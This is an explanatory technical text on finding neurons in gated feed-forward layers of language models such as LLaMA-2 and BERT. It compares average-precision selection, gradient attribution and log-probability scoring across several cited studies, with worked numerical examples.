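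Their measure is average precision (AP), which ranks the sentences from highest output to lowest. For each sentence that contains the concept, it takes the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain the concept, then averages these shares. Suppose two of ten sentences mention birds, and a unit ranks them first and third. Its AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the unit's outputs all had the opposite sign, these sentences would rank tenth and eighth, for an AP of (1/8 + 2/10) / 2, or 0.16. AP depends only on the order of the sentences, and it rewards high outputs on the concept but not low ones.

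Suau and colleagues tested the units with the highest AP by fixing them at their average values on sentences with the concept and then generating text. With 60 units fixed for "bird", the largest model they used continued "Once upon a time" with text about an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 fixed, it mostly repeated the word "bird". Setting expert units to zero did not effectively remove a concept.

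The units are the outputs of four weight matrices in each layer, two in attention and two in the feed-forward part. GPT-2 large has 414,720 of these units, of which 184,320 are hidden units of the feed-forward layers. Each hidden unit is counted once because an ordinary feed-forward layer has one input matrix. A SwiGLU layer has two, gate and up, so the same method would count each hidden unit twice.

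### Counting outputs in LLaMA-2

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to languages, and one of their models was LLaMA-2. Its 7B version has 32 layers, each with 11,008 hidden units and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. The number of hidden units is

32 × 11,008 = 352,256

The gate and up matrices have one output per hidden unit, and the down matrix has one per coordinate of the residual stream. The number of feed-forward outputs is therefore

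32 × (11,008 + 11,008 + 4,096) = 835,584

The four attention matrices add 4,096 outputs each per layer, which brings the total to 1,359,872, the number of neurons Kojima and colleagues list for the model.

| Model | Hidden units | Feed-forward outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 352,256 | 835,584 | 1,359,872 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 552,960 | 1,310,720 | 2,129,920 |

"1 percent of the neurons" can therefore mean about 3,500, 8,400 or 13,600 in the same 7B model. The units counted also differ in kind. A down output is one coordinate of what the whole layer adds to the residual stream. Coordinate k is the sum of a × (entry k of the down vector) over all 11,008 hidden units in the layer. Zeroing one down output removes the same coordinate from all 11,008 vectors that the layer adds together, while zeroing a hidden unit removes one of those vectors entirely.

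The product a never receives a score, because it is computed from the gate and up outputs and is not itself the output of any matrix. Under a literal reading of the definition, the gate is scored by z, its value before the nonlinearity. This doesn't affect a count of positive gates, but it does affect averages over tokens, which Kojima and colleagues used in place of the maximum. Suppose z is 6 on one token of a prompt and −3 on the other four. The average of z is −1.2, while the average of SiLU(z) is 1.08. A second prompt with z = 0 on every token ranks above the first by average z but below it by average SiLU(z).

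### The highest and lowest scores

Kojima and colleagues used 500 texts in each of six languages. For each language, they treated its texts as positive and the other 2,500 as negative. They averaged over tokens because a language is present throughout a text, while a concept may appear in one word. They suspected that outputs with unusually low values on a language also matter, so they selected the 1,000 outputs with the lowest AP as well as the 1,000 with the highest.

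To test the lists, they fixed the selected outputs at their median values on the target language and had each model generate 100 texts from only a start marker. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No change | Highest 1,000 fixed | Lowest 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
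| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

In LLaMA-2, the only gated model of the three, fixing only the highest-scoring outputs had almost no effect. For Chinese, it raised the share from 0 to 2 percent, while fixing only the lowest-scoring outputs raised it to 4 percent and fixing both groups raised it to 50 percent. Part of the gain from fixing both may come from changing twice as many outputs. The effect was also larger when the model had a task. When prompted to translate a sentence into "a target language", LLaMA-2 7B answered in German 66 percent of the time with both groups fixed, up from 0 percent.

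The low scores may be useful because the sign of most outputs is arbitrary. A LLaMA-2 layer has seven weight matrices, and only the gate matrix feeds a nonlinearity that treats the positive and negative values of a single output differently. For the other six, reversing the signs of matching sets of weights doesn't change the model's predictions. These six produce 74 percent of the outputs, and it is largely chance whether one that is sensitive to French has high or low values on French text. Kojima and colleagues don't give this explanation, but they associate the lowest-scoring outputs with negative values.

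Most of the selected outputs were in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues also found language neurons at both ends of LLaMA-2, using only the sign of the gate, so the location in this model family does not seem to depend on how activation is defined.

### Neurons for a type of fact

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the method to study factual knowledge in LLaMA-2 in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. A fact such as "the CEO of NVIDIA is Jensen Huang" has a subject, a relation ("is the CEO of") and an object. The paper investigated whether the model has neurons for the relation itself, which it would use for any company.

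The researchers took 12 relations with more than 300 facts each from an existing dataset, including a person's mother, a landmark's country and a star's constellation. For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and turned the rest into short questions. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly, assuming that it uses its relation neurons when it succeeds. For negative examples, they added four times as many questions about other relations. They then scored each output by how well its average value over a question's tokens separated the relation's questions from the negative examples, measured by average precision (AP).

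Unlike Kojima and colleagues, they used only the feed-forward outputs and only the highest scores. They set the top 3,000 outputs for each relation to zero and compared the first two tokens of the model's answer with those of the correct answer. As a baseline, they zeroed 3,000 random outputs and averaged the results over ten draws.

The 3,000 outputs are 0.36 percent of the feed-forward total, but the number of hidden units removed by zeroing them is unknown. If the list contains both z and u of the same hidden unit, zeroing the second has no further effect. A list without down outputs could therefore remove from 1,500 to 3,000 hidden units.

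Zeroing the neurons on a relation's own list lowered accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations in both the 7B and 13B models, while zeroing random neurons made little difference. The test facts shared no subjects with the facts used for selection, so the drop can't come from neurons that store individual people or companies. With only 50 test facts per relation, one fact changes accuracy by 2 percentage points, so small differences are unreliable.

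Randomly chosen outputs are a weak control here, as in Tang and colleagues' study, because the selected outputs were mostly in the middle layers. A better control is to zero the outputs listed for other relations. On average, this had little effect until the lists reached 3,000 to 10,000 outputs, though some lists lowered accuracy on another relation and others raised it. Zeroing the outputs for a person's sport strongly reduced accuracy on the position they play, probably because the model needs to know the sport first. In the 7B model, 5 of the 11 other relations' lists raised accuracy on people's mothers when zeroed.

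Another possible problem is that the questions about one relation share their wording. An output that responds to the word "CEO" would have a high AP for that relation, and zeroing it could make the question harder to understand without affecting how the model recalls facts. An experiment in other languages partly addresses this concern. Liu, Chen and colleagues translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and zeroed the outputs they had found in English. Accuracy fell in nearly all cases, so the lists must contain more than detectors of particular English words.

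The number of outputs that must be zeroed to damage a relation varies widely. Zeroing 50 outputs lowered accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 percent, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20 percent after zeroing 50,000. For most relations, the large drop in accuracy came at 3,000 or 10,000 outputs.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also checked whether zeroing only the later entries on a list causes wrong answers. Over the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 test questions correctly with the top 1,000 outputs zeroed but not with the top 3,000. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, just 25 of these answers became wrong. The model usually failed only when both parts of the list were zeroed, and they take this as evidence that a relation depends on many neurons together. This may also explain why they saw effects from zeroing while Suau and colleagues, who typically changed tens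 or hundreds of units in a different model, did not.

The relation neurons are mostly in the middle layers, whereas Kojima and colleagues found language neurons in the early and late layers of the same models. Both studies averaged activations over tokens and scored neurons by AP. They differed in whether they included attention outputs and neurons with low scores, but the difference in location seems more likely to come from studying relations rather than languages. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has to process the words of a question before it can represent the relation.

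### Selecting by one projection at a time

In Appendix E, Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B model with other candidate pools, each time zeroing the 3,000 outputs with the highest AP.

| Outputs scored | Candidates | What zeroing 3,000 removes | Effect on the relation's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate, up and down | 835,584 | hidden units and coordinates | clearest drop |
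| gate only | 352,256 | 3,000 hidden units | similar to gate, up and down together |
| up only | 352,256 | 3,000 hidden units | little |
| down only | 131,072 | 3,000 coordinates of layer outputs | inconsistent |
| attention only | 524,288 | 3,000 attention outputs | inconsistent |
| all matrices | 1,359,872 | a mixture of all these | similar to gate, up and down together |

The down-only result is hard to compare with the others because the intervention is different. It removes about 2 percent of the layers' output coordinates, each of which combines contributions from thousands of hidden units. A poor result might mean that relations do not correspond to single coordinates, or that removing coordinates is a poor way to disrupt relations.

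The gate-only and up-only experiments each remove 3,000 hidden units, and zeroing u removes the same write as zeroing z. The difference between their results must therefore come entirely from which units each score selected.

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that it does not make sense to consider the up-projection alone. That is reasonable advice for this search method, but it does not imply that the up-projection contributes little to factual recall. Every hidden unit on the gate-only list also has an up value, and without it the unit would output nothing.

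### Why the up value selects worse

A likely reason is that the sign of the up value is arbitrary, although Appendix E does not test this. Training is about equally likely to produce a hidden unit or a version of it with the sign of its up value reversed, and the two rank the prompts by average up value in opposite orders.

If a hidden unit's up value separates one relation perfectly from the others, its AP is 1 in one version. In the other version, every question about the relation ranks below every other question, which gives an AP of about 0.11 when there are four negative questions for each positive one. An output unrelated to the relation would score about 0.20, so the search would rank the reversed version below hidden units that have nothing to do with the relation. It would miss about half of the units whose up value distinguishes the relation.

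The gate does not have this problem, because its sign is part of what the layer computes. A hidden unit that contributes strongly to the layer's output on a relation's questions will usually have a positive z on those questions, so high AP is the right thing to look for.

Losing half of the candidates may be enough to explain the result for some relations but not for others. The search still fills its 3,000 places, but some go to weaker candidates. Most relations lost much of their accuracy only at 3,000 or 10,000 outputs, so a list missing half of the best ones could well have little effect. For constellations, 50 outputs were enough, so one would still expect a visible loss of accuracy if up values were otherwise as informative as gates.

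Closed gates may therefore be a second reason. An up value can be high on every question about CEOs while the gate is negative. The hidden unit then usually writes little to the output, so removing it changes little. This is probably common, because Tang and colleagues' 95th-percentile threshold of 0.515 means that nearly all gates in LLaMA-2 70B are closed on at least about half of tokens. Selecting by the gate carries the opposite risk, that the up value is close to zero, but no nonlinearity holds the up value near zero over half of its range.

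An experiment could separate the two explanations by filling half of the 3,000 places with the up values that have the highest AP and half with those that have the lowest. The damage should come close to that of the gate-only list if the sign is the main problem, and stay small if closed gates are. Kojima and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2, where outputs with high and low scores worked much better together than separately, favour the sign explanation. This evidence is only indirect, because the researchers mixed outputs from all seven matrices in their lists and fixed them at typical values instead of zeroing them.

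The number of hidden units shared by the gate-only and up-only lists would also be useful, but Appendix E does not report it. Two random lists of 3,000 hidden units would have about 26 in common, or more if both concentrate in the same layers. An overlap near that level would mean that z and u identify almost unrelated sets, while a large overlap would mean that a minority of hidden units causes most of the damage. It is unclear whether anyone has published this figure for any method that changes only the projection.

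Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) re-examine the method's assumptions in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They find that the results depend on which internal signal is used to identify the neurons, which is consistent with the gap in Appendix E. They also find that the number of relevant neurons varies across relations, so a fixed list of 3,000 will be too long for some and too short for others.

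Some weak results are due to the relation being tested rather than the signal. Zeroing the top 3,000 outputs had only a moderate effect on the relation between a product and its company. Hirlimann and colleagues attribute the lack of a strong set of neurons for this relation to the many different kinds of product it covers. When they restricted the relation to cars and their makers, ablation had a substantially stronger effect.

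## Knowledge neurons identified by gradients

Gradient methods estimate how much each neuron contributes to a particular output, such as the probability of the correct answer to a question, by combining the neuron's activation with the gradient of that output. A large activation alone does not make a neuron important, because some neurons are highly active on almost any text.

Liu, Chen and colleagues ranked hidden units by their average up value and found that this selected relation neurons poorly. However, a gradient method for LLaMA-2 uses the up value, and its developers report that this identifies better neurons than using the gate output. The two values are mathematically interchangeable for this kind of score, so the reported advantage needs another explanation.

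### Knowledge attribution in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts. They used BERT, an older model with ordinary feed-forward layers that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", their method estimates how much each neuron raises the probability that BERT assigns to "Dublin".

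Write P(w) for the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is w, P′ for its gradient, and w̄ for the activation the neuron actually has. The attribution is

Attr = w̄ · ∫ P′(α · w̄) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The formula scales the activation from zero to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the activation. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral by a sum of m = 20 steps:

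Attr ≈ (w̄ / m) · Σ P′(k · w̄ / m), for k = 1 to m

The gradient at the actual activation alone can misrepresent a neuron's effect. Suppose P(w) is sigmoid(2w − 1) and the neuron's activation is 3. The probability is then 0.993, and setting the activation to 0 would lower it to 0.269, a difference of 0.724. But the curve is almost flat at w = 3, so multiplying the activation by the gradient there gives only 0.04. The 20-step sum gives 0.70.

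A neuron that handles grammar or wording may have a high attribution on one prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways, using an average of 8.6 templates per relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest attribution. They then kept only the neurons shared by most of a fact's prompts, adjusting the required share for each relation until its facts had an average of two to five neurons. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure with raw activation in place of attribution.

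| | Attribution | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |

The zeroing test favours attribution because the attribution score already estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron. Texts from the web provide more independent evidence. On texts that contained both parts of a fact, its knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.49, compared with −0.02 on random texts. The neurons that the baseline selected averaged 2.47 and 2.24 respectively, so they were highly active whether or not the text was related to the fact.

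### One neuron or a whole layer

For a single neuron, the exact integral has a simple value. Integrating a gradient from one point to another gives the difference between the two endpoints, so

Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

This is the effect of zeroing the neuron. Measuring it directly requires setting the neuron to zero and running the model again, with a separate run for each of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Gradients take less compute because one backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron.

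The method saves computation only if it scales many neurons together. Dai and colleagues report that processing a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Scaling the neurons one at a time would have required 36,864 × 20 × 9 gradient computations, or about 6.6 million, too many to finish in that time. They must have scaled many neurons at once, most likely a layer at a time.

If a whole layer is scaled from zero, a neuron's attribution is its share of the effect of zeroing the entire layer, and the exact attributions add up to that effect. This share can differ from the effect of zeroing the neuron alone. Suppose two neurons both promote "Dublin" and either would be enough. Zeroing one changes almost nothing, but each is attributed about half of the effect when both are scaled together.

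### QRNCA and the up value

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) adapts the method to gated layers, mainly in the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, and calls the result query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA).

The BERT method needs a one-word answer. QRNCA avoids this limit by turning each question into a multiple-choice one, with wrong options drawn from the answers to other questions in the same field. The model must reply with only a letter, and P is the probability of the correct letter. Chen and colleagues shuffle the options and use three prompt templates so that the result doesn't depend on one letter or one wording.

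They then compute each neuron's attribution with the formula used for BERT, taking the up value u as the activation. They sum each neuron's attributions over a question's prompts and divide by the total for all neurons, which makes scores comparable between questions. Neurons that score above a threshold form the question's cluster.

The next step reduces the weight of neurons that appear in many clusters. It multiplies each attribution by

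log(number of clusters / (number of clusters containing the neuron + 1))

With 100 questions and natural logarithms, a neuron in four clusters has a weight of log(100/5), or 3.0, while one in 49 clusters has a weight of 0.69. A neuron in 99 clusters has a weight of zero.

Chen and colleagues removed "common neurons", those that still appeared in more than a set percentage of clusters, from the 20 neurons with the highest final scores. This left an average of 13 neurons per question for school subjects and 15 for languages. They compared the down vectors of some of the common neurons with the vocabulary and found that these neurons promote option letters, punctuation, month names and words such as "in" and "and".

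### More specific but weaker effects

Chen and colleagues tested QRNCA on 552 high-school exam questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. They doubled or zeroed the up values of the neurons found for a question and recorded the percentage change in the correct answer's probability. They divided the average change on the questions for which the neurons were found by the average change on unrelated questions, so a ratio of 1 means the neurons affect both equally.

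| Method | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' method with multiple-choice questions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Attribution to the up value only | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| With down-weighting of shared neurons | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full QRNCA, without common neurons | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the filters. Attribution to the up value alone improves only slightly on the adapted baseline in three of the four columns. Removing the common neurons raises the last two ratios from 10.4 to 41.2 and from 8.5 to 36.0. The gap between QRNCA and the baseline is therefore weak evidence about the choice of the up value. Chen and colleagues also do not specify which of the gated numbers the baseline uses.

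The filters make the effects more specific but smaller. For languages, zeroing the baseline's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 87 percent on related questions and 48 percent on unrelated ones. Zeroing QRNCA's neurons lowered it by 56 percent on related questions and raised it by 1.6 percent on unrelated ones. The ratio of the related change to the unrelated change is unstable when the unrelated change is this small. If that change had been 3 percent, the ratio would have been 19 instead of 36. The ratio of 41.2 for doubling is also hard to reproduce, because the average changes that Chen and colleagues list, 248.64 and 6.91 percent, give 36.0.

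They also counted how often an intervention turned a correct answer into an incorrect one or the reverse. Zeroing changed 24.8 percent of the language answers with QRNCA and 16.0 percent with the baseline. Doubling changed 16.6 percent with QRNCA and 14.3 percent with the baseline. QRNCA is still better by this measure, but its advantage is much smaller than in the ratios. The difference was larger for school subjects, where zeroing changed 18.2 percent of answers with QRNCA and only 3.8 percent with the baseline, even though zeroing the baseline's neurons lowered the probability of the correct letter by 86 percent. It probably lowered the probabilities of the other letters as well.

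### Why the up value and the gate output get the same score

Chen and colleagues note that one could differentiate with respect to either the up value, u, or the gate output, s, which they define as the value after the nonlinearity. They chose the up value because their tests showed that it "can obtain better QR neurons".

If the method scales u from zero and leaves s unchanged, the product is s · (αu) = αa when u reaches a fraction α of its value. If it scales s instead, the product is (αs) · u = αa. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input at each α whether the method scales u, s or the product itself.

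The gradients differ, but only by the factor that the multiplication in front of the integral restores. By the chain rule, ∂P/∂u = s · ∂P/∂a and ∂P/∂s = u · ∂P/∂a. Multiplying each gradient by its own activation gives

u · ∂P/∂u = s · ∂P/∂s = a · ∂P/∂a

In this equation, the u, s and a that multiply the gradients are the neuron's actual values, and all the gradients are taken at the same fraction α. The equality holds at every step, so the three attributions are the same for any number of steps. It also holds if the method scales a whole layer at once, because each neuron's product is then αa whether u or s is scaled.

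The only condition is that the other factor keeps its original value. Within one layer it always does, because u and s are both computed from the layer's input, which comes before anything the method changes.

The arbitrary sign of the up value doesn't matter here either, because the sign of its gradient reverses with it. So the up value can work in an attribution even though its average is a poor way to select neurons.

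### Possible reasons for the reported advantage

If the formula gives u and s the same score, something else must differ in Chen and colleagues' comparison. They describe the alternative as using ∂P/∂g to compute the final scores, where g is the gate output. Read literally, this could mean that they replaced the gradient but kept u as the factor in front. The score would then be

u · ∂P/∂s = u² · ∂P/∂a

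This is not an attribution to either number. On token 4 of the earlier example, where u is 8 and the product is −2.15, the correct score is −2.15 times the gradient with respect to the product, while the mixed score is +64 times that gradient. The mixed score would favour neurons with large up values even if their gates are closed, and would have the wrong sign whenever u and s have opposite signs, so it would probably select worse neurons.

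Alternatively, the implementation may have taken the gate value before the nonlinearity, or scaled several layers together. In the second case, the two paths would no longer match, because shrinking the up values in early layers changes the input to later layers and therefore their gates, while shrinking the gate outputs changes the later up values instead.

Chance may also have contributed. Each question has only about a dozen neurons, and the effects on unrelated questions are sometimes very small, so selecting a few different neurons near the cutoff could change the ratios noticeably. It is unclear which explanation is right, but none of them would mean that the up value contains more knowledge than the gate output.

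### Scaling the gate before the nonlinearity

For a single neuron, the exact integral for the gate pre-activation z is the same as for the other three numbers, because setting z to zero also sets the product to zero. The approximation differs because the product follows the SiLU curve instead of growing in proportion to α.

Suppose the output is proportional to the product and the up value is 1. Scaling u, s or a then gives the exact answer with any number of steps, while scaling z gives the following values, in units of the gradient with respect to the product.

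| z | Exact | Scaling z, 20 steps | Scaling z, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.03 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

The error is a few percent when the gate is open. If the gate is strongly closed, the score can have the wrong sign, but the score is then small unless the up value is large. So if the method scaled one neuron at a time, switching from u to z would change few entries on a short list of the highest-scoring neurons.

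The differences can be much larger when a whole layer is scaled at once. As z goes from 0 to −4, the gate output passes its minimum of −0.28, almost four times as far from zero as its final value of −0.07. At intermediate steps, neurons with closed gates therefore have much larger outputs than they do on the actual text, and the gradients of all the other neurons are computed with these larger outputs in place.

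A toy network with two neurons shows how much this can matter. Both neurons have an up value of 1, but one has a gate of 4 and the other a gate of −4. The network's output is the product of their two activations, −0.28. Scaling both up values gives each neuron an attribution of −0.14. Scaling both gate pre-activations gives the first neuron −0.73 and the second +0.45, so the attributions still add up to −0.28, but the second neuron appears to raise the output. Real networks are less extreme, but defining "the gate" as the value before the nonlinearity can still produce a different list of neurons from defining it as the value after.

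### Language neurons by attribution

Chen and colleagues found that neurons for school subjects formed visible clusters in the middle layers of LLaMA-2 7B, while language neurons were spread more thinly across the layers. They suggest the model uses knowledge of a language at every stage of processing. Tang and colleagues counted gate signs and found most language neurons near the first and last layers of LLaMA-2 70B.

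The choice between the up value and the gate output can't explain this difference on its own. Tang and colleagues measured how often a gate opens on Wikipedia text, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a neuron affects which letter the model chooses on translated factual questions. A neuron that is active on all French text but doesn't affect the letter would score highly in the first study and near zero in the second.

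QRNCA's weighting also penalizes general language neurons. Suppose the clusters come from the 600 language questions, 100 of which are in French. A neuron that appears in the clusters of all the French questions has a weight of log(600/101), or 1.8, while a neuron that appears for just one question has a weight of 5.7. This is because the method was meant to find what is specific to a question, and all 100 French questions share a language.

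### Grammar neurons in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, cite the report of better neurons as their reason for using the up value to search for grammar neurons in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model incomplete sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and looked for neurons that help predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

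To find sentences whose next word could be only one part of speech, they had GPT-4o mini complete each sentence ten times and kept those where all ten completions and the original continued with the same part of speech. For each sentence, they then computed attributions with ten steps and took the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer. In each layer, they kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech, and used a statistical test to discard those that appeared about equally often for all four.

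This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1 percent of the total. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41 percent of cases on average, compared with 3.6 percent for random neurons. The random set had the same number of neurons in each layer, so differences between layers can't explain the result. But the selected neurons all had high attributions, while most random neurons contribute little to any prediction. A more informative control would use neurons with equally high attributions that showed no preference for a part of speech.

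Saki Norouzi and colleagues found between 84 and 231 grammar neurons in each of the 32 layers. They selected the highest-scoring neurons within each layer instead of ranking all neurons together, which made it very likely that they would find some in every layer. The result does not show that every layer is equally important for grammar.

They also trained a classifier to predict the part of speech for a new sentence, based on which of these neurons had high attributions. Its accuracy averaged 84 percent across layers and was 91 percent with the last layer alone. However, attributions measure a neuron's effect on the model's prediction, so they already contain information about the answer. For example, a neuron that promotes verbs will tend to have a high attribution when the model predicts a verb. The experiment therefore does not show that the part of speech can be read from the up values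 themselves.

### Pruning by the gate projection

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, use attributions to decide which neurons to remove. They propose that some influential neurons encode shortcuts that helped on earlier data but hurt on a new task. They compute each neuron's effect on the model's highest output score on ten examples from the task. They then try removing between 5 and 40 percent of the highest-scoring neurons in a single layer, and choose the layer and percentage that give the best accuracy on those examples.

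They apply the method to the gate projection and scale a neuron's weights instead of its activation. Scaling the gate vector by α multiplies z by α on every token, so this is the case where the path differs from the product's path. They also tested the other two projections on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative.

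| Projection used | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| gate | 82.35 | 92.14 |
| up | 81.84 | 91.02 |
| down | 79.53 | 90.36 |

The gate gave the best results, but its lead over the up projection was about 17 of 3,270 questions on BoolQ and ten of 872 sentences on SST-2. When Ali and colleagues repeated the gate experiment on BoolQ with five random sets of ten examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, more than the 0.51-point difference between gate and up. Setting either of a hidden unit's two input vectors to zero removes the unit, so the small gap must come from the neurons, layers or percentages that each search selected.

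Ali and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the gate. The first is that it modulates the interaction between the up and down projections. This is true, but the gate output and the up value are multiplied together, so each scales the other. The second is that the gate projection has far more parameters than the other parts of the feed-forward layer, but their own table of matrix sizes contradicts this. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gate and up matrices are both 4,096 × 11,008 and the down matrix is 11,008 × 4,096, so all three have the same number of weights. The three matrices are also equal in size in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

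For Qwen2.5 7B, the table lists gate and up matrices of 3,584 × 18,944 and a down matrix of 152,064 × 3,584. The size given for the down matrix must be a mistake, because that matrix has one row for each of the 18,944 hidden units. Even if the size were correct, the largest matrix would be the down projection, not the gate.

### Good and bad neurons

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang et al., 2026) introduces NeuronLLM, which applies the same attribution formula as QRNCA to a different output. QRNCA uses the probability of the correct letter among all words in the vocabulary. A neuron that makes the model more likely to answer with any letter, right or wrong, raises this probability and gets a high score. NeuronLLM uses the probability of the correct letter relative to the four options, so a neuron that raises all four equally scores zero.

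Li and colleagues compared QRNCA and NeuronLLM on 300 questions about the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organisation. Doubling the activations of the neurons selected by QRNCA raised the probability of the correct option by 139 percent on average, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106 percent. Doubling those of NeuronLLM's neurons raised the probability of the correct option by 155 percent and lowered that of the wrong options by 23 percent. Zeroing QRNCA's neurons lowered the probabilities of all four options on 272 of the 300 questions.

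NeuronLLM also uses neurons with strongly negative attributions, which it treats as "bad" neurons that hinder the task. In LLaMA-2 7B, zeroing 100 good neurons reduced accuracy by 42 percent of its original value, averaged over four tasks. Splitting the 100 between good neurons, which were zeroed, and bad ones, which were doubled, reduced it by 51 percent. Using neurons chosen with QRNCA's output measure reduced it by 30 percent. Li and colleagues adapted QRNCA to whole tasks by combining its scores over several questions, as they did with their own scores, so the difference between 30 and 42 percent comes mainly from the choice of output.

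They do not specify which of the gated numbers they scale, which matters only if they used the gate before its nonlinearity.

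## The product of gate and up-projection as the activation

Only one of the numbers a SwiGLU neuron computes multiplies its down vector, and that is the product a. Leaving out bias terms, the output of a feed-forward layer with n neurons is

output = a₁ · d₁ + a₂ · d₂ + … + aₙ · dₙ

where aⱼ is the product of neuron j on the current token and dⱼ is its down vector. The sum is exact, and the only quantities in it that vary from token to token are the products. To write the same sum with the gate output s, one would have to multiply each term by the up value u as well.

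Researchers who want to divide a layer's output among its neurons therefore usually use the product, a, as each neuron's activation. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), a study of how a model's neurons align across languages, defines activation this way and writes the layer as the same sum. *Prox* (2026), which is about skipping neurons that matter little on a given token, also separates the three numbers, but calls the product s and the gate output h.

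The residual stream is a running sum too, so the decomposition extends to the whole model. A token's final vector is its initial embedding plus the outputs of the attention layers plus every neuron's write. LLaMA 7B has 352,256 neurons, so it makes that many writes per token. The model's predictions do not separate as cleanly into contributions from each neuron, because the last steps are nonlinear and each write also changes what later layers compute.

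### Why the size of the product is not enough

Because the scale of a is arbitrary, neurons have to be compared by the length of their writes, which is the absolute value of a times the length of the down vector. But two writes of equal length can have very different effects, because the direction of the down vector determines which tokens become more likely. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final vector with that token's output embedding, and this score is called the token's logit. Ignoring the final normalisation, a neuron directly adds a · (d · embedding) to a token's logit.

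Raising a token's logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits start at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Added to the four logits | Resulting probabilities (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3, 9, 24, 64 |
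| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 20, 7, 20, 53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 20, 7, 20, 53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 64, 3, 9, 23 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | 0, 9, 24, 67 |

Adding 6, 4, 4, 4 to the logits has the same effect as adding 3, 1, 1, 1, because only differences between logits matter. Doubling the coefficient of a neuron that adds 3, 1, 1, 1 makes it add 6, 2, 2, 2, and the first token becomes the most likely one. Reversing the sign of that coefficient reduces the first token's probability to nearly zero.

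### Scoring a write by log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou turn this into a score for each neuron. Let x be the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and let w be the correct next token. The score is

log p(w | x + a · d) − log p(w | x)

Here p is the probability from applying the output embeddings to an intermediate vector, as if the model ended there. In the example, adding 3, 1, 1, 1 raises the first token's probability from 3.2 to 19.7 percent, so the score is log(19.7/3.2), or about 1.8. Unlike integrated gradients, the method uses one forward pass per sentence and no gradients.

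Their formula for the coefficient describes an ordinary, ungated layer with one key vector per neuron, and they give no gated version for Llama-7B, one of the two models they test. In a gated layer, however, the coefficient times the down vector equals what the neuron adds only if the coefficient is the product of gate and up-projection.

For the test, they took questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. They kept those where the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens and ranked above other answers of its type, which left 3,141 sentences for Llama-7B and 1,350 for GPT-2 large. On each sentence they ranked the feed-forward neurons in eight ways, zeroed the top ten and ran the model again.

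| Neurons ranked by | Probability of correct token, Llama-7B (%) | GPT-2 large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no neurons zeroed | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| increase in log-probability | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| increase in probability | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| log-probability from the write alone | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| coefficient size ÷ rank of correct token | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 ÷ rank of correct token | 18.1 | 5.8 |
| length of down vector | 21.3 | 7.1 |
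| coefficient size × length of down vector | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| coefficient size | 22.9 | 8.6 |

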